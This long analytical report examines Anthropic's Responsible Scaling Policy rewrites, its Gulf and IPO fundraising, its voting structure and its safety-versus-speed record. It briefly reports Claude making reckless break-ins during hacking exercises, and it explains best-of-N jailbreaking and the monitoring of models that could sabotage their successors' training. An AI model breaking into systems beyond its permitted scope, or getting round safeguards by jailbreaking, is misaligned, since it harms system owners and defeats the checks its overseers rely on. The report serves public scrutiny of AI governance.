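The changes to testing are fairly easy to defend. Anthropic was right that nobody knew how to calculate the sixfold buffer, and a precise figure with no scientific basis does not make anyone safer. A critic could still object that the company relaxed rules it had just broken. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one subject area, it had not designed its tests to establish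 the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

The footnote about rivals was a much bigger change, and Anthropic did little to draw attention to it. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it left the footnote out of the list of notable changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment, without mentioning that it now depended on competitors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, did quote the footnote.

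Anthropic made the change on insiders in the month when it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. The timing is awkward because the change made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can ask for temporary access, and those are the employees best placed to steal a model. It argued, plausibly, that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick for getting past the model's refusals than through theft.

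### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Under the industry recommendations, developers should have a "strong argument" for each dangerous ability that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will try to advance these recommendations but cannot commit to following them on its own.

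Anthropic's own commitments are more modest. It will keep at least ASL-3 protections against people with basic scientific training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It will extend those protections to more uses of its models once the models can help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. If its models become able to sabotage important work, such as the training of their own successors, it will report on the models' abilities and tendencies and how it monitors them.

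Semafor reported the rewrite under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, while Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called its own article *The end of voluntary pauses*. An appendix to version 3.0 does still require Anthropic to delay in some situations, but only for "highly capable" models:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
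- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay until it does.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost or less, the company will also make a "significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

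The threshold for "highly capable" is very high. In practice, a model meets it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that rate as a 35-fold increase in effective compute each year. Two years at that rate would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200 times, which the company rounded to 1,000. A model could be dangerous in other ways long before it reached that level, and the duty to delay would not apply.

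Anthropic also removed an earlier threshold, which a model reached when it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security and explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from a model with harmful aims of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage the same day. The statement about Opus 4.6 is the clearest sign that the old rules were beginning to constrain Anthropic. But at this threshold the rules required security measures and a document, not a pause, and Anthropic was already writing much the same document voluntarily.

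The company replaced its promise to pause with two kinds of publication. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. One is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Another is to find more ways around the company's safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them. By April it had met two, one of which was to launch some unconventional security research projects. Launching a project is much easier than finishing it, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

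Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and any it uses internally that could pose significant additional risks. In each report, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead, but if the decision relies heavily on that comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

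The reports could also make future resignations more informative. Staff with ordinary clearance receive the unredacted reports, whereas under version 2.2 most received only summaries. Anthropic says they will be able to raise concerns if the public version omits something important. Confidentiality rules would still limit what they could reveal, but someone who resigned could at least say whether the public report was misleading.

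Later revisions were smaller. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that doubling the pace of AI progress did not mean doubling the productivity of researchers. It also made explicit that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, which is not a commitment to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and kept the roadmap, the Risk Reports and the appendix on competitors.

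### A late safeguard and a level rival

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far deadlier than Covid-19. The safeguards it thinks are necessary will take another six months. A rival is already selling an equally capable model.

Under version 1.0, Anthropic must pause training as soon as its tests give a warning, then find out whether the warning is correct. If it is a false alarm, the company can write better tests, update the policy and continue. If the model is close to the dangerous level, Anthropic cannot resume until it has defined the next safety level and put the containment measures in place. If the model is already past that level, the company must lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives must consider deleting them. An ordinary competitor does not count as an extreme emergency, so Anthropic still waits six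 months and probably loses customers.

Version 2.2 of the policy still requires Anthropic to have safeguards ready, but a footnote might let it lower them if a rival lacked equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to such a weapon and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat. It can sell the model before the stronger safeguards are in place if it describes the gap in a Risk Report and explains why going ahead is justified. If the explanation depends mainly on a rival already selling something similar, the board and the trust must approve it.

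Now suppose the model is also good enough at AI research to count as highly capable. Anthropic is not in the lead, so the rule about a lone leader does not apply. If Anthropic has strong evidence that the rival and anyone else close behind have contained the risk, it must wait until its own protection is as good. If the rival is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell, Anthropic has no duty to delay.

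So only careful competitors can make Anthropic wait. That follows from the company's view that pausing alone achieves little, but it makes Anthropic's opinion of its rivals much more important. Zarkesh argued that the company has an interest in thinking poorly of them. Version 3.0 gives it another reason to do so, because Anthropic has to delay for rivals only when it has strong evidence that they are careful.

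### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters. If it paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

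This argument was equally good in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors and promised to pause anyway. The company's account of what it had learned since then is more persuasive. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alert other companies and governments to the danger, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the models could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that newer models were available by the time they finished.

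That uncertainty made the duty to pause hard to apply and hard for outsiders to check. It may also have discouraged honesty. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, point out that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

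Some of the safeguards may also have been impossible. Anthropic cites a RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights, which found that the highest security level it describes, against the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic said it could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

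Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said he was "affirmatively excited" about the new policy, and that the old one had some perverse effects that could have become much worse as AI improved. He also conceded that neither version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis, which is a stronger argument for regulation than for either version.

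Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the rewrite but came to prefer it. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Under the old promise, if a safeguard was late, the company could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have invoked the footnote, which would have given it an incentive to claim that it was adding little risk even when that was untrue. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly and explain why.

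### The case against it

Outside critics have made most of the case against version 3.0. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued in April that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking its promises in practice, but thought it should still lose trust. In a second post, he described flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy.

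The dispute over broken promises depends on what Anthropic led people to expect. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under another copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled conversations with Anthropic employees who had definitely not presented the policy as conditional on what other companies did. One person's memory is weak evidence, but the company's public statements were similar. In 2023, Anthropic told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy. Williams and Freund agree that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Because of the footnote, Anthropic did not violate the wording of version 2.2, but it had ample opportunity to tell people how much the promise had changed.

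The footnote also does not make the two versions equivalent. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it might lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise only if competitors raise theirs or it has a clear lead. The policy therefore used to favour stronger safeguards when competitors' actions were uncertain, but now favours going ahead.

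They had other worries too. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. Publishing a report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high and explains why it is releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals and assesses its own progress. It must get an outside review only when the public report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. The company could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would have forced it to stop while others continued, so the argument against pausing alone doesn't explain why it left them out.

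Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it believed the problem required collective action. Anthropic later did more of this, and in June Amodei called for the government to have the power to block a model's release. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy Anthropic's weaker promises but not its new reports. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's, so the effect could be large.

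Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety legislation, included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about Anthropic that thezvi reproduced in October. He objected that the company had abandoned commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document Anthropic uses to meet legal requirements, contains no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Amodei replied at length and, according to thezvi's summary, defended both as necessary for flexibility.

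The record only partly supports the harshest criticism, that a promise is worth little if the company drops it when it starts to constrain it. The promise did affect Anthropic's behaviour at ASL-3, where the company says it developed filters for dangerous questions and answers to comply. Amodei says these filters are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. Anthropic also says that when it changed the policy, no competitor had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. But it thought such a choice was likely, and the original promise was meant for that situation. The promise therefore had some effect while Anthropic could keep it without falling behind, but it gave outsiders no protection once the company expected that to change.

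### What former employees said

Of the three people who resigned publicly, only Zarkesh is known to have criticised the change. He did so in half a sentence of his letter, with a link to Williams and Freund's analysis. He was still at Anthropic when version 3.0 took effect, but his criticism adds little to what outsiders could already find in the policy texts.

Neither Coxon's thread nor Sharma's letter mentioned the change. Sharma resigned fifteen days before version 3.0 took effect, and there is no evidence that either event caused the other.

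Zarkesh did praise Anthropic for delaying its next pretraining run. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei gave the similar example of the first Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had in February 2026 but did not release generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. Version 3.0 of the policy has no threshold for hacking, so it did not require the delay. Anthropic sometimes holds back without being required to, but outsiders cannot tell from the policy when it will do so again.

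## What are the objections to how Anthropic has raised money?

When Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, it argued that one company could not hold to a standard its competitors ignored. Dario Amodei had made much the same argument about funding in July 2025, when he told staff in a leaked message that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He acknowledged that this would enrich dictators but said staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money. The message is the best evidence for critics who think the company relaxes its principles when they put it at a disadvantage. Other critics are more concerned about what Anthropic now owes its investors than about who those investors are.

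### From FTX to the stock market

Anthropic's early backers included FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder went to prison for fraud. According to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment, a site that trades private shares, FTX held about 8 per cent of Anthropic, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for a reported $884 million. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google.

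The valuations in the table come mainly from Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. The lead investors for May 2026 come from Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

| Date | Money raised | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private round | $61.5 billion |
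| September 2025 | $13 billion; ICONIQ, Fidelity and Lightspeed led the round | $183 billion |
| November 2025 | Deals with Nvidia and Microsoft | $350 billion |
| February 2026 | Private round | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion; Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $81 billion from the stock market listing and $26 billion from seven technology companies | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price |

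Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent on their first day of trading, from $83 to $97. Counting only existing shares, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), and $1.3 trillion at the close. Its "fully diluted" value, which includes shares that don't exist yet, such as those employees can claim through options, was $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.8 trillion at the close. Reports that give $1.5 trillion for the offer price and $1.3 trillion for the close mix the two measures, which makes it look as if the shares fell.

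Nearly all the money from the listing went to Anthropic. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, and the founders seem to have been the only sellers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares, which adds up to 23.6 million. Each received about $280 million for less than 2 per cent of their holding.

### What the Gulf memo conceded

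In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei wrote that democracies needed to decide how powerful AI enters the world, because authoritarian states might otherwise overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Anthropic turned down Saudi investment that year on national security grounds. But a firm from the United Arab Emirates, another Gulf state, bought Anthropic shares that FTX had owned.

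In the July 2025 message, which WIRED obtained, Amodei named the Emirates and Qatar as possible sources of investment and wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him calling "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He called this a real downside and said he was not thrilled about it.

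Amodei wanted any Gulf investment to be "purely financial", giving the investors no leverage over the company. But he admitted that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give them "some soft power". He also feared that Anthropic might struggle to raise the largest sums without agreeing to other things the investors wanted. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gained an advantage by moving closer to Gulf governments. Because the industry had no common position, he wrote, Anthropic had to deal with the problem alone. OpenAI already had Emirati state backing for a $500 billion data centre project, according to Kurko.

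About six weeks after the leak, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), joined the $13 billion round, and Anthropic named it among the significant investors. In its own announcement, QIA (2025) called Anthropic "a leading AI Safety and Research company", so the investment also linked a state fund to Anthropic's reputation.

The investment does not directly contradict Amodei's essay, which was about who should decide how AI develops, because a shareholder without influence has no part in those decisions. But his own remark about soft power weakens that defence. No Gulf investor is publicly known to have changed a decision at Anthropic, though such influence would rarely become public. The prediction about enriching dictators has probably come true. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between that round and the listing, so even after dilution by new shares,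 Qatar's stake should be worth several times what it cost.

The claim that Anthropic needed the money looks weaker in hindsight. thezvi points out that by the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could have done without Qatar's part of a $13 billion round. Amodei couldn't have known this when he wrote the message, and a large cash balance also helps a company sign long contracts for computing power. Still, by November 2026 investors wanted more shares than were available. About half of the institutional accounts that applied for shares received none, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

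Anthropic has indicated that the listing is probably its last sale of new shares for the foreseeable future. That reduces the soft power Amodei worried investors would have, because they have less to offer. But anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares, including governments it would once have turned away.

### Who controls the votes

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, divides the company's shares into five classes, so owning a large part of the company does not necessarily bring control.

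| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on ordinary matters, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited special matters | No |
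| N | Google, Amazon and other business partners | Generally none | Yes |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. Class A and Class F shareholders elect the other three, who include Dario and Daniela Amodei. If every Class A shareholder voted to replace Dario Amodei as a director and Founder LLC voted to keep him, he would keep his seat by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. Issuing more Class A shares would not change the result, because the voting weight of the founders' share adjusts. Any four of the seven founders can decide how Founder LLC votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

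This voting structure strongly protects against a takeover or a shareholder revolt. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors. The structure also keeps Google and Amazon from voting on the decisions of a company that competes with them.

It gives outsiders much less protection against the founders. If four of them decided to take more risks with safety, public shareholders could not stop them, so the trust would be the main check. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei, though it could replace the directors it chose with people willing to do so. The trust also has little record to judge, since directors it chose became a majority only in April 2026, according to the business ethics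 professor Ewan Kingston.

thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The board does have a safety and risk committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither comes from AI research.

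Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from an ordinary safeguard, the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee.

Another concern is who can overrule the trust. In June, before the public filing, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, although a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust arrangement. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. This gives outside investors less power over the trust, but employees can have financial motives too. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, staff with valuable shares joined Microsoft and other investors in pressing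 for his return, and he was back within five days. Anthropic partly addresses this by basing employees' special votes almost entirely on the shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most votes have given up some of their own gain.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of Class N shares alongside the listing. AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought another $6 billion between them. All seven sell chips or computing services, so they benefit when Anthropic expands. They can influence Anthropic without votes because it depends on what they supply and has promised to keep buying it.

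According to a draft of the prospectus that thezvi discusses, Anthropic has committed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. This includes $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. Spread evenly, the total is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If it held back a model for safety reasons, it would lose sales while its bills stayed the same. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a similar warning in the prospectus that slower growth could strain the company's finances and increase the risk of default.

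But the listing also made it easier for Anthropic to afford a pause. It has about $230 billion in cash, enough to cover those average payments for three and a half to five years, not counting salaries and other costs. Amodei said the stronger financial position "strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", and promised not to bend to business or political pressure. In 2023 Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It can probably afford a short pause now, but its contracts would make a long one extremely expensive.

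### What the filing tells investors

The risk warnings, which fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, describe possible catastrophes partly as threats to Anthropic's business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that an accident at any frontier lab could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and a regulatory backlash, even if Anthropic's models were not involved. The company also says that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand.

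Anthropic's reputation for caution can also cost it money. Newsbeast, a Greek news site summarising a Politico article, reports that Anthropic warned that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules and unfavourable treatment in government contracts. The company also warned that visa decisions could affect its employees. The prospectus also lists the more ordinary risk of failing to keep key staff. At Anthropic that risk is closely tied to the company's reputation, which had helped attract Coxon.

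Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its leaders might make decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times. Anyone who bought shares after that warning will find it harder to complain if the company delays a profitable model. But thezvi thought the prospectus played down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

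### Who objects

Most of the specific criticism of Anthropic's fundraising comes from outsiders. The technology site Futurism headlined its report on the Gulf memo *So Much for Ethical AI*. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton business school, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". Some AI safety advocates opposed the listing itself. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, an open letter that week called it a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good".

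Former employees have said very little about fundraising, and none of the three who resigned publicly is known to have objected to a particular investor or funding round. Coxon protested on the day of the listing, but he was demanding a ban on self-improving AI. Sharma wrote of pressures without saying whether any came from investors, and Zarkesh's main complaint was about racing. Some criticism may have gone unnoticed, but the case against the Gulf investment currently rests on Amodei's own words and the judgment of outsiders.

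### The case for taking the money

Anthropic's basic reply is still its founding argument that useful safety research needs frontier models, which need a great deal of capital. The company spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, far more than a research charity could expect to raise. But the need for a large budget does not show that any particular investor was acceptable. The argument also has no obvious limit, because it can justify further compromises as long as frontier models keep getting more expensive.

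On 18 October 2026, Anthropic offered a different kind of answer by committing 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, 5 per cent of the fully diluted company would be worth about $75 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay groups of people directly, for example in response to AI's effects on jobs. About half of Anthropic's employees also pledge shares to charity through a scheme in which the company matches their pledges. Together with the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares, these commitments would dedicate roughly a fifth of the company to public purposes.

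The fund would spread the gains from AI more widely, but it would not reduce the pressure to grow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board may add another 2 per cent of the shares each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. The first such rise could increase the fund's stake from 5 to 7 per cent, more than doubling its value because the company would also be worth 1.5 times as much. Anthropic will own the fund, and the shares it holds will carry no votes. When Anthropic announced the plan, it had not disclosed the baseline or how it would govern the fund.

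## Has Anthropic put commercial pace ahead of safety?

A growing AI company needs better models to sell, and Anthropic's critics fear that it builds them faster than it can make them safe. Their oldest charge is that the company promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities and then broke that promise.

### The promise not to push the frontier

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but no known Anthropic document contains a rule against selling the most capable model on the market.

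Several people remember hearing such a rule in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier, but the post in which he said so is no longer online. The pseudonymous writer Gwern said he came away from a long conversation with Dario Amodei in late October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but would release only "second-best" ones and wait for a competitor to move first. A critic of the company reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression.

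These recollections are not entirely independent, because Gwern wrote his down after Moskovitz's remark had caused a debate. Several Anthropic employees, asked about the story at a social event, reportedly said that the company had never made an explicit commitment and had only been following a strategy at the time. Amodei may have made a promise, or people may have mistaken his description of a plan for a promise.

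Anthropic's releases fitted the supposed rule for about a year. Claude 2, for example, was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the frontier, and many of its later models have also advanced the frontier. Zarkesh's account of the company's early strategy is probably secondhand, because he joined seven months after Claude 3 Opus came out.

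The fairest criticism is that Anthropic published a statement that it didn't want to speed up the field, then began to lead it. Critics have found no announcement that its policy had changed. This criticism doesn't depend on what Amodei said in 2022.

### Nathan Calvin's list

In October 2026 the argument turned to more recent decisions. Nathan Calvin, the advocate for AI safety laws, responded to a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shown to Congress by asking what kind of company Anthropic was and listing nine things that troubled him. Amodei replied with a list of his own, and thezvi published both lists.

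| Calvin's complaint | Cost to Anthropic | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| An in-house team to design chips | Not known | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Payments that are largely due even if it doesn't use the capacity | Ordinary business |
| Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | Probably none, since it saves researchers' time | Ordinary business |
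| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Capacity it could have sold to customers | Ordinary business |
| Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | Trust among people who had relied on the pause commitment | Necessary for flexibility |
| A legal compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Little beyond criticism | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins | A public retreat | Could have been handled better |
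| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Criticism | Could have been handled better |
| The draft bill | Anger among its usual allies and a promise to revise the text | Could have been handled better |

Calvin may have understated the computing deals. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of it conditional. One of the largest deals is with a rival, Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI. Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

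Amodei is right that a company whose demand grows every month has to book computing power years ahead. His point about dates is weaker, because he published his call for a slower pace in September, and Anthropic was signing or amending agreements with SpaceXAI from May to October.

The letter to Congress is one of the more serious items, though it cost little money. It concerned Claude's break-ins during hacking exercises. Anthropic reported three break-ins on 30 July and a fourth in September. The company told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The misconfiguration does not explain the recklessness that Anthropic's own assessment found. Lawmakers depend on companies for accounts of such incidents, and Anthropic put the blame where it would least damage its product. It later backed away from this explanation.

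The draft bill is harder to judge. Amodei had called in June for a power to block models, and Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) explains how narrowly the bill would have defined it. The Commerce Department would have had to show a federal court an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, and to explain why a milder measure would not work. Federal rules would have replaced some existing state rules on transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting.

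In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic seemed more worried that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill". Bullock thought it was weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, but better on auditors' access to information. He added that someone who cared about safety might still want weaker emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust after its clash with the Defense Department.

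Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the company's draft bill as text for discussion and promised to make the states' role clearer. thezvi replied, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill contains.

### Amodei's list

Amodei argued that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed Calvin's examples. These are the main ones:

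| Decision | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 | About four months of wider sales and much of a lead over competitors |
| Strict filters on biology questions | Frustrated scientists, and rivals who advertise looser filters |
| Support for SB 53, California's AI transparency law | Political risk at a time when regulation was unpopular |
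| The clash with the Defense Department | An official designation as a supply-chain risk |
| Amodei's call for government power to block models | Intense public attacks |
| Support for controls on chip exports to China | Friction with suppliers on which it depends |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Short-term revenue that he called significant |

The Mythos delay is the strongest evidence that Anthropic has not put commercial pace ahead of safety. Anthropic could have sold the model to everybody but offered it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before other models with similar hacking abilities became widely available. Amodei conceded that a general release would have been "much more economically rational", but he did not estimate the lost sales.

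A biology filter that lets almost no dangerous question through will also block many harmless ones, and Amodei says months of work have not solved the problem. The overblocking hurts biomedical researchers, customers whom Anthropic particularly wants to attract.

Anthropic gave up less by supporting SB 53, since the law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, much of which the company already did. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version. But it had been less keen on SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill. An August post, apparently written by Amodei and reproduced by the newsletter archive The Code, describes the company as having been "ambivalent" about that bill.

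The Defense Department dispute began in February 2026 over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and with defence contractors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The ruling spared Anthropic some of the damage, but the company could not have counted on that when it took its stand.

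Amodei's call for government power over models may have led to more than hostile comments. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, and the company took the model down. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an essay by an anonymous biologist, argued that Anthropic had partly brought this on itself, since Amodei had just compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and asked for regulation, but it does not show that his words caused the order.

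Amodei acknowledged that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. thezvi accepted that the downsides were substantial, but thought other legitimate considerations had in several cases forced Anthropic to act as it did.

### The data retention reversal

Banks, law firms and hospitals handle confidential material, so they like zero data retention (ZDR), under which Anthropic keeps no copy of their data. But without stored data, some kinds of misuse are almost impossible to detect.

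Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each version independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A system that can review the whole series will detect the pattern, which a filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record may miss. The same is true of spying or extortion campaigns that an attacker splits into many innocent-looking tasks.

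On 9 June 2026, with the release of Fable 5, Anthropic ended zero data retention (ZDR) for its most powerful models. It would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of business customers who had negotiated ZDR. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that there was no opt-out. Anthropic promised not to train its models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

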